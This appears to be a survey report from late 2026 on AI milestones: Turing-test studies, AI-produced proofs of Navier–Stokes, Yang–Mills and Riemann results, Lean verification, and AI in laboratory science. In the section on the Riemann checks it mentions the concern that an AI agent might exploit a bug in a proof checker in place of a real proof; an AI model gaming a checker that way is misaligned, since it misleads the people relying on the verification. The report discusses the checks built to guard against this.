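Success in English might depend on the large amount of English text in the training data. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, therefore ran a test in Finnish in May 2026 and published it in September. They preregistered a prediction that judges would beat chance, meaning the machine would fail. Models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In an earlier study with human imitators, even second-generation Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

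The machine was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. To reduce their own influence, the researchers described the experiment to the model and had it write its own persona prompt. The persona was a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who sometimes forgets details and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added one instruction, to match the length of the human candidate's answer. Matching the length may have helped the machine by removing a clue.

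Each of the 36 participants judged one game. In the final verdicts 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers scored accuracy as

(correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

which gives (17 − 16)/36, or about 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The machine therefore passed by the rule they had set in advance.

This rule is easier to satisfy with a small sample. Of the 33 judges who decided, 52% were right, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 67%. At least 23 of the 33 would have had to be right to show that judges did better than chance. If Finnish judges in general could find the human 65% of the time, an experiment of this size would show that they beat chance only about one time in three. The result does rule out accuracy close to the 97% that judges in Canterbury achieved, but it can't show whether the machine is indistinguishable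 from a human or only hard to spot.

The conversations were also short for the time they took. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each participant judged one game while answering questions in another, and the median judge asked only five questions.

Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 of the individual rounds. They were right in only 2 of those rounds and wrong in 15. The model had learned the informal register that both the researchers and the judges expected it to lack. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal history or for typical features of AI text.

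### Speech, friends and expert judges

Machines have done worse when judges can hear them. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested speech-to-speech systems and found that human judges correctly classified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine, so passing in text doesn't mean passing on a telephone call.

Wellyanto and colleagues also made the test harder by asking a machine to imitate one particular man in front of people who knew him. Their system used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations, a personality test and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues served as judges. When the other candidate was the man himself, 13 of the 20 judges identified him. When the other candidate was a friend imitating him, judges chose the machine over the friend in 7 of 10 games.

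Neither result differs significantly from chance, and there were too few games to detect anything but a very large effect. Still, these judges knew the person well, even if they weren't experts on AI, and many of them chose wrongly after up to ten minutes.

Jones and Bergen leave it to future work to run tests of an hour or more and to use judges who are experts in AI or psychology, have money at stake or can practise with feedback. No published test seems to have combined interviews of that length with expert judges. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market about a high-quality Turing test, was still open in a copy from May 2026, and commenters did not think that a published experiment qualified. One of them expected AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as the human candidates, and interviews that each last hours.

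### The bet for 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wrote a strict version of the test for a bet in 2002. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029. The winner chooses a charity to receive the full $20,000.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial, and each session has at least three trials. The computer must meet two conditions:

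- at least two of the three judges decide that it is human;
- when the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three people.

Luck would play a large part in any one trial. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would still fail the second condition 7 times in 16. Three trials would also take 72 hours of interviews, about as long as all 1,023 of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, but produce only nine verdicts on the computer.

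Kurzweil or either of the other two members of the committee that oversees the bet can call a session before 2029, but whoever calls it must find the money. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, doesn't have to hold more than two sessions before the final one. There is no sign that anyone has held one yet. After the Eugene Goostman announcement, The Daily Dot explained that five-minute conversations fell far short of the rules. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil also found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

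Forecasters disagree about whether he will win. On Metaculus, Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) stood at 85% in October 2025. A month later, traders gave a pass by the end of 2029 only 52%, a figure listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*

### Which versions machines have passed

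The table shows where each version stood in December 2026.

| Version | Status |
|---|---|
| Three parties, 5 minutes, lay judges, persona | GPT-4.5 passed in results released in 2025 |
| The same without a persona | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 failed with undergraduates; unclear with Prolific participants |
| Three parties, 15 minutes, lay judges, persona | GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed in results published in May 2026 |
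| Three parties, in Finnish, persona written by the model | ChatGPT 5.2 passed in May 2026, but in only 36 games |
| No time limit, compared with a man imitating a woman | GPT-4-Turbo failed; newer models untested |
| Speech | Machines failed in results published in February 2026 |
| One known person, judged by friends | Too few games to tell |
| Interviews of an hour or more with expert judges | Untested |
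| Kurzweil–Kapor rules | Untested |

If the conversational milestone means passing the standard five-minute test, AI reached it in 2025, at least a year before the Riemann proof. If it means passing the Kurzweil–Kapor test, the proof came first, although no current model has taken that test, so nobody knows whether one would pass.

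## Solving open problems in mathematics

Thirteen months before the Riemann proof, the best-known claim that AI had solved open problems turned out to be wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand questions, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a list of them online. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers.

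Genuine solutions followed within months. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's theorem prover, Aristotle, solved Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged that the AI had worked more or less autonomously. But people first had to work out what Erdős had meant, and similar results using similar methods had already been published. Many Erdős problems are open mainly because few specialists have tried them, so a competent mathematician may need only a few days to solve one.

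### From minor problems to famous ones

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a much better-known Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in a row give 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid gives 180. Erdős found that grids with a carefully chosen spacing do somewhat better, and he conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better than those. Understanding AI describes OpenAI's result as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

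Alpöge announced several results over the summer, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. In July he and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It holds that if a certain quantity calculated from such a rule is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind must reverse the original. A counterexample is easy to check by calculating the quantity and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means no rule can reverse the original. In August Alpöge posted a hundred-page proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a claim that takes far more work to check.

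Mathematicians were also using AI much more in their everyday research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures exclude undisclosed AI use. Part of the increase could also come from mathematicians becoming more likely to disclose their use.

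Companies seldom announce failures, so their announcements are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds. On 1 September Epoch AI released a set of 68 significant Erdős problems that should give a better estimate. Bloom selected problems that were open in August, and each is stated in Lean. An AI system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Because the list and the budget are set in advance, every unsolved problem counts against the system, and nobody can choose the easy ones afterwards.

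In October OpenAI released 722 papers at once. About 45% came with Lean code, but Lean had not always checked the paper's main result. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, which is impressive but much weaker than the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers that had no code.

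### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. The main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the effects of friction, pressure and the outside force. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

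Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether it can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids are made of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations no longer described the fluid.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, listed four statements, and proving any one of them wins the prize. Under statements A and B, smooth flow lasts forever when no outside force acts, in unlimited space for A and in space that repeats like wallpaper for B. Under C and D, flow can break down in those same two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

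OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down (statements C and D of the official problem). In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin shape. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite even though the speed grows without bound.

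This result meets the official pass condition but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up by itself. C allows a force, which A excludes, so both could be true. A fluid might break down when stirred in a particular way but flow smoothly forever when left alone. Someone who had defined the milestone as settling the open question would not have counted OpenAI's proof.

The problem is hard because the force must be smooth. Without that requirement, anyone could choose a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and define the force f as whatever makes the two sides equal. The force could then supply the blow-up itself, as an invented equation with a single quantity v shows. Suppose friction slows v down and a force f speeds it up, so that v′ = −v + f. The choice v = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1, but it needs the force f = 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite too. The equation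 v′ = v² has the same solution with no force, because v drives its own growth. In OpenAI's proof, the blow-up similarly had to come mainly from the fluid's own motion. The terms for acceleration, pressure and friction all become huge, but they cancel so precisely that the force left over stays smooth.

### The method that people had already begun

The strategy came from Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Since 2013, most mathematicians working on blow-ups had used computers to simulate a promising flow, then proved that the errors in the simulation did not matter. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that used no computer. According to Quanta Magazine, this made him and Córdoba oddballs in the field.

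They build a flow in layers, each a small, fast-varying ripple added to the existing flow. Tao (2026) explains that the slower parts of the flow amplify the new ripple exponentially until it dominates, while the ripple has almost no effect on the slower parts. The next, finer ripple then grows in the same way. If the first stage takes half a second, the next a quarter and so on, infinitely many stages finish within one second, and the flow's speed grows without bound even though each layer's speed stays finite.

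By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this approach to produce a blow-up in a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the method did not meet the prize conditions.

Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the approach about a year before the OpenAI announcement, using language models to work through the possibilities. According to Scientific American, on 15 August 2026 they proved that the Euler equations, which describe only fluids without friction, could blow up under a smooth force rather than a rough one. Lean verified the proof a week later.

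### Eighty-eight hours with 10,000 agents

OpenAI began its own attempt on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Its researchers had a new internal model, still in training, which they considered significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading public model. They assigned groups of agents to every open Millennium problem and several easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D, so the company did not have to guess whether the answer would be a proof or a counterexample.

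One of the easier problems was the Euler equations with no outside force, for which nearly 100 agents produced a blow-up in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They told different groups to explore different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received this kind of guidance.

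The agents reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes). Each of the 10,000 agents wrote an average of 13 million tokens, perhaps as much text as a hundred long novels.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that, at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million, and the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's actual spending may differ, because the company has not disclosed the cost of running its internal model. It does not intend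 to claim the $1 million prize for solving Navier–Stokes.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's results just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had planned to spend longer making the proofs readable but hurried after learning that news of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

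He also suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from the pair's unpublished work, because they had kept drafts in Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. In its announcement, however, it conceded that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The company later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

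No outsider has published a check of that investigation, so the question remains open. The similarity between the two approaches is weak evidence for Buckmaster's suspicion, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their method, which OpenAI's paper cites, and the agents could read stored web pages. The rumour may have helped more than any draft could, because a team that believes somebody has just solved a problem has a much better reason to spend millions of dollars on it than a team that fears it may be impossible.

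OpenAI recognises Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority for the Euler equations with a force and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the solution as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models, following a strategy closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. The society also worried that mathematicians outside OpenAI cannot use the model for their own research. Researchers who depend on the same companies' public tools are also concerned about whether they can safely use them for unpublished discoveries.

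### A verified proof and a paper that differ

OpenAI published the Lean code with a written proof that is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed, in a study posted on 6 October, that the code is not a translation of the written proof, although readers had assumed it was.

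Hansen still thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but he objects that it differs from the one in the paper. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If they did, the milestone has been reached, because one valid proof is enough, but Lean would have verified only the proof in the code. The proof in the 166-page paper would have to pass ordinary peer review, and a mathematician who mastered it might still not know why the verified proof works.

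The statement check would not reveal this, because code can prove exactly the right theorem by an argument that is not in the accompanying paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the mathematical problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review.

### Half of the Yang–Mills problem

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results from an unreleased model. One extends the Kakeya conjecture from three dimensions to any number. The conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. Another result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain problems. OpenAI published the model's output for both results so that specialists could examine it.

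The third result concerns the Yang–Mills existence and mass gap problem, another of the seven Clay problems. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well, but they usually rely on approximations. Solving the problem requires proving that the theory exists as consistent mathematics without approximations, and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part, so the prize problem remains unsolved.

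OpenAI asked five outside physicists to judge the claim. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint, after checking that the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the existence problem. They published the code but not the model's 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". Nobody has explained why the written proof remains secret. The verdict deserves some weight because the physicists checked the correspondence themselves, and outsiders can repeat that check from the code. But OpenAI chose the physicists, and five people are far fewer than the dozens who examined the Riemann proof.

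Checking the statement can also be much harder than it was for the Riemann hypothesis, which was already stated in Mathlib in a few lines. Mathlib still lacks many of the concepts needed to state other problems. Xena Project reports that one attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs over 10,000 lines of new code. The AI company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that people had already proved. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena Project's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of the crucial ones carefully. If AI keeps producing proofs about more specialised objects, people may take longer to work out what has been proved than Lean takes to check the proof.

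### What Alpöge and Claude contributed to the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude from 6 October to mid-November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from Alpöge's note on how they divided the work.

They started from a known proof of a related result. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One of the proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial equals zero at the same point. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity two at x = 3, which one can detect because its derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the argument does not apply to them directly.

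Alpöge had a simpler "toy" problem in which two different ideas, one of them new, worked together. He looked for a setting in number theory where the same combination might work and guided Claude to it. The plan was to chain together many theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each link doing part of what multiplicity does. Claude suggested that for a sum over the whole numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge says Claude made tens of such contributions.

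Alpöge says he knew little about automorphic forms, the branch of mathematics the proof relies on, so Claude did more than fill in details he could have supplied with enough time. But Alpöge chose the direction, and the new idea in the toy problem came before Claude took the lead.

Besides the original hypothesis, the proof establishes the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the function that Riemann studied. It does not establish it for every wider family of such functions, as unwire.hk notes.

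### Whether the Riemann checks could all be wrong

The checks on this proof were thorough partly because mathematicians had become less sure of Lean. During 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and in August Lean's developers published two reports on faults in its kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) also recalls the worry that an AI agent might exploit such a fault instead of writing the proof. He has not yet seen an agent do this unless explicitly asked to.

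Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, responded with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. To guard against bugs in the software that runs con-leche, Breitner then used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

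Claude therefore helped to build one of the checkers that approved Claude's own mathematics. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only check, but Lean's official kernel verified con-leche's proof, and several checkers from other programmers also accepted the Riemann proof. The checks ran on an exported copy of the proof, which could not execute any malicious code hidden in the original files. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that someone rebuilt the whole project on an offline machine and got an exactly matching export of more than 61.5 billion bytes. A shared error in all of these programs is possible but extremely unlikely. Contrary to the news report, the Lean and Mathlib communities had also done the statement check. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told The New York Times that he was 98% or 99% confident in the proof.

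### A fluid with no outside force

In the Navier–Stokes paper they posted on the same day as the Riemann proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge claim that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. If they are right, they have answered the question that OpenAI's proof left open. Their flow would also disprove statements A and B, which a blow-up caused partly by an outside force cannot do.

A key step in their 79-page paper depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release with it but promised to release later. By early December, no report of its release had appeared, and nobody outside the team had confirmed the result. The claim is worth taking seriously because the same pair's Euler proof passed Lean's check, but a forecaster should not yet count the problem as solved.

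The table compares the evidence for the four results on the Clay list as it stood in early December 2026.

| Result | Steps checked | Statement check | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force (OpenAI) | Yes, in Lean | Hansen thinks it solves the problem; Clay's review continues | Mathematicians are reading the paper, but the Lean proof differs from it |
| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI) | Yes, in Lean | Yes, by five physicists whom OpenAI chose | The physicists do not claim full understanding, and the written proof is secret |
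| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | Yes, by several independent checkers | Yes, by the Lean and Mathlib communities | Nobody yet understands the whole proof |
| Navier–Stokes without force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Not fully, because a data file is missing | No outside check reported | A 79-page paper is available |

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians used to accept a proof because experts had read it and followed the reasoning, so checking a proof largely meant understanding it. Lean can now check a proof without anyone understanding it. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the Riemann proof that checking and understanding "are now clearly two quite different things", according to Hindustan Times.

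The difference between confirming a result and explaining it matters especially for the Riemann hypothesis, because hardly anybody doubted it. Computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie where Riemann expected, and mathematicians had built a large body of work on the assumption that he was right. Maynard said mathematicians "really wanted to know why it was true". A proof that only confirms the hypothesis secures that work but gives mathematicians no new methods.

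Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof before understanding all of it. Calegari defended Alpöge using the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's view, Alpöge had found the book with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. Calegari added that the real work on the hypothesis could now begin. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics published a protest against presenting such results as advances in mathematics.

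Some of that work began within days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a draft explanation of the mathematical methods. Volunteers analysed the code and found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds tools the argument needs, including established theories that nobody had put into Lean. When the volunteers tried to delete unused code automatically, they could remove only about 8%, and the shortened version would not compile.

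Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, then cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to about 76,000 with colleagues and Claude, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. They replaced each definition with the longer expression it stood for, which turned the proof into one long chain of steps. This exposed repetition across separate files, which they removed. They also replaced some sections with new arguments, then packed the result back into definitions. The new proof compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer instead of 21 hours on a powerful one. Another version, of about 300,000 lines, includes explanations for human readers.

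ITHome estimates that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, compared with the 250,000 that Alpöge and Claude originally produced. The estimate assumes each page still corresponds to the same number of lines, which is doubtful after such heavy compression. Even so, a team of specialists could read a proof of that length. Nobody has read it in full so far, and it has no accompanying paper. Claude wrote all the new code and explanations, so mathematicians will have to check whether the explanations describe what the code does, as Hansen's team did for Navier–Stokes.

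Alpöge expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler one. If he is right, human understanding may lag behind the proof by months. But the code could also become shorter without revealing a central idea, in which case understanding might lag by many years.

### Whether success depends on a method that people began

People contributed to each of these results by steering the AI and by developing the mathematics it started from. OpenAI's researchers chose which problems to pursue, when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and which findings to share among the agents. This was mostly management, and software could plausibly take over much of it, as OpenAI's system already used Codex to select the ideas worth sharing. Alpöge's steering was more mathematical, because he recognised that his toy problem resembled the Riemann hypothesis and knew where to look for a similar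 structure.

The earlier mathematics is harder to replace. The Navier–Stokes proof draws on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the Yang–Mills proof draws on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, says Balaban's programme had "no obvious showstoppers" but was very complicated. He believes ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the AI mainly added a great deal of highly skilled labour.

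The Riemann proof fits this description less well. Mathematicians had known Stepanov's argument for decades but had not been able to transfer it to whole numbers, and the missing steps seem to have included new ideas as well as hard work. Tao said in March that people prize the hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing kinds. The proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell which of these it contains.

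There may also have been another way to prove the hypothesis. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University said that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. Masullo acknowledges that the draft has problems and considers it far from ready. If he can repair it, then a person was close to proving the hypothesis without AI in 2026, and AI proved it months or years sooner. If he cannot, there will be a stronger case that AI did something people could not soon have done.

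The record is consistent with the view that AI can finish methods people have begun but cannot start its own. It is weak evidence for that view, however, because nearly every famous problem has attracted several promising methods, most of which have stalled. Before 2026 few mathematicians were following the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Balaban's programme had been unfinished for decades. Those methods were easy to identify as the right starting points only after the AI had succeeded with them.

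The mass gap should be a better test. Witten believes it has no starting point comparable to Balaban's work, and he guesses a proof is "pretty far off", though he adds that he may sound foolish. A proof might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons, so he thinks it would matter far more to physicists than the existence result. His guess deserves more weight than most because he knows the problem well and gives a specific reason. However, experts have been badly wrong about such dates. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

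## Solving open problems in the experimental sciences

No program can check a proposed answer to a famous problem in biology or chemistry, so AI's results on the Millennium problems don't show that it can solve famous problems in those fields. A biologist with a hypothesis about a protein has to make the protein, test it and work out what the result means. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each biomedical test as slow, costly and only partially informative. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come from areas where checking is relatively fast.

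### Experiments as checkers

Some experiments take days, but a clinical trial can take years and cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*. Experiments can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, ten of them true, and each is tested in an experiment that supports 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. The experiments will support about eight true hypotheses and 50 false ones, so only about 14% of the apparent discoveries will be real. Repeating the experiments on those 58 would raise the share to about 72%, but would take more time and money and lose one or two of the true ones.

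An AI that chooses hypotheses well is therefore much more useful to a laboratory than one that merely produces many. If 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, the first round of experiments would support 80 true ones and 45 false ones, so 64% of the apparent discoveries would be real.

### How protein structures became predictable

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists tried for decades to predict that shape from its sequence. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. But since 1971 researchers had been depositing the shapes they found in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gave developers a large set of solved examples.

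The field also had a clear score. In a contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994, entrants predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The organisers lay each prediction over the real structure and count how many amino acids are close to their true positions. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with percentages of 40, 65, 85 and 98 scores 72. Because the score gives partial credit, developers could tell whether a change had helped even when their predictions were still far from good.

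In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved a median score of about 92 for its protein structure predictions, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods, and two of its creators later shared a Nobel Prize. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to narrow, specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. Biologists had in effect already done the slow checking, so DeepMind could treat an experimental problem as a computational one.

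Many open problems have neither a large set of solved examples nor a score for measuring progress. One is the purpose of vaults, hollow particles that animal cells contain by the thousand. Biologists discovered them in 1986 and have proposed about a dozen theories of what they do but confirmed none, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Mice that cannot make the main vault protein have no obvious health problems, so removing vaults reveals little about what they do. Researchers also cannot score one wrong theory as closer to the truth than another. The origin of life is a similar problem, because scientists know of only one case and cannot observe it.

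Drug development has plenty of data, but finding out whether a drug works takes a long time. Business Today reports that AI agents at Stanford University catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week and found that drugs had been 48% more likely to reach the market if they targeted genes active mainly in particular cell types and in an on-or-off way. That may help companies choose better drugs, but they will still have to wait for trials to show whether each one works.

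### Which stages AI can do

Scientists have to choose a question, form a hypothesis, design a test, run it, interpret the result and persuade others. The table shows roughly who did each stage in recent projects.

| Stage | AI systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Picked leads within a topic | Chose the topic |
| Form a hypothesis | Proposed many, some of them good | Corrected misunderstandings and decided what to test |
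| Design the test | Suggested methods, some of them faulty | Found and fixed the faults |
| Run the test | Ran computer experiments and some repetitive laboratory work | Did most laboratory work |
| Interpret the result | Processed data and images quickly | Caught errors and judged what the result meant |
| Persuade others | Drafted papers | Reviewed and challenged the claims |

AI seems strongest at proposing hypotheses, partly because it can read far more than a person. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, asked Google's Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Overnight the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one. Her laboratory had considered dissolving the clusters of proteins that switch the MYC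 gene on. Co-Scientist instead suggested sticking them together until the gene became unreadable, which a colleague said they had never thought of.

Pertl and the colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting Co-Scientist, which had treated the clusters as the drug instead of the target. When she later repeated the request and added the time and budget limits of a doctorate, it returned no viable hypothesis.

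Robots can run some experiments. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (Yin, 2024) describes Adam, a 2009 system that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast and identified the functions of several genes. But Adam's hardware was built for one kind of experiment. According to Scripps News, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London says robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively.

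### Hypotheses that laboratories have confirmed

In a 2024 experiment at Stanford, a team of AI agents designed dozens of small proteins meant to bind to new variants of the Covid virus. Two worked when scientists tested them, according to Vanguardia's *Una flota de agentes de IA podría acelerar el descubrimiento de fármacos*. The experiment could succeed even though most of the designs failed, because the test was quick enough to try them all and the team needed only a few successes.

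The same group makes a more ambitious claim about lung cancer, but with weaker evidence. Using only information from before January 2025, its agents proposed attacking a protein called B7-H3 with an antibody that carries a toxic drug. The US Food and Drug Administration later gave a breakthrough designation to a pharmaceutical company's treatment of this kind, and the researchers regard this as independent validation. However, companies had been testing such drugs against B7-H3 in patients for several years before 2025, so the agents could have picked up the approach from the literature. The researchers stress that the agents' findings still need laboratory and clinical tests.

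Anthropic's work on vaults in November 2026 went through more of the stages. Its researchers used Claude to search 15 billion protein sequences for relatives of the main vault protein. Claude found candidates in 29 large groups of bacteria, four groups of archaea (another kind of single-celled organism) and viruses that infect bacteria. It then helped choose 44 genes, which the researchers put into the bacterium *E. coli*, according to iXBT's *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). Fifteen produced proteins that could be purified, and seven of those formed particles that looked like vaults. Cryo-electron microscopy, a more detailed method, confirmed the shape of four, according to Thomas's *Des chercheurs ont utilisé Claude pour cartographier une structure cellulaire en 3D*.

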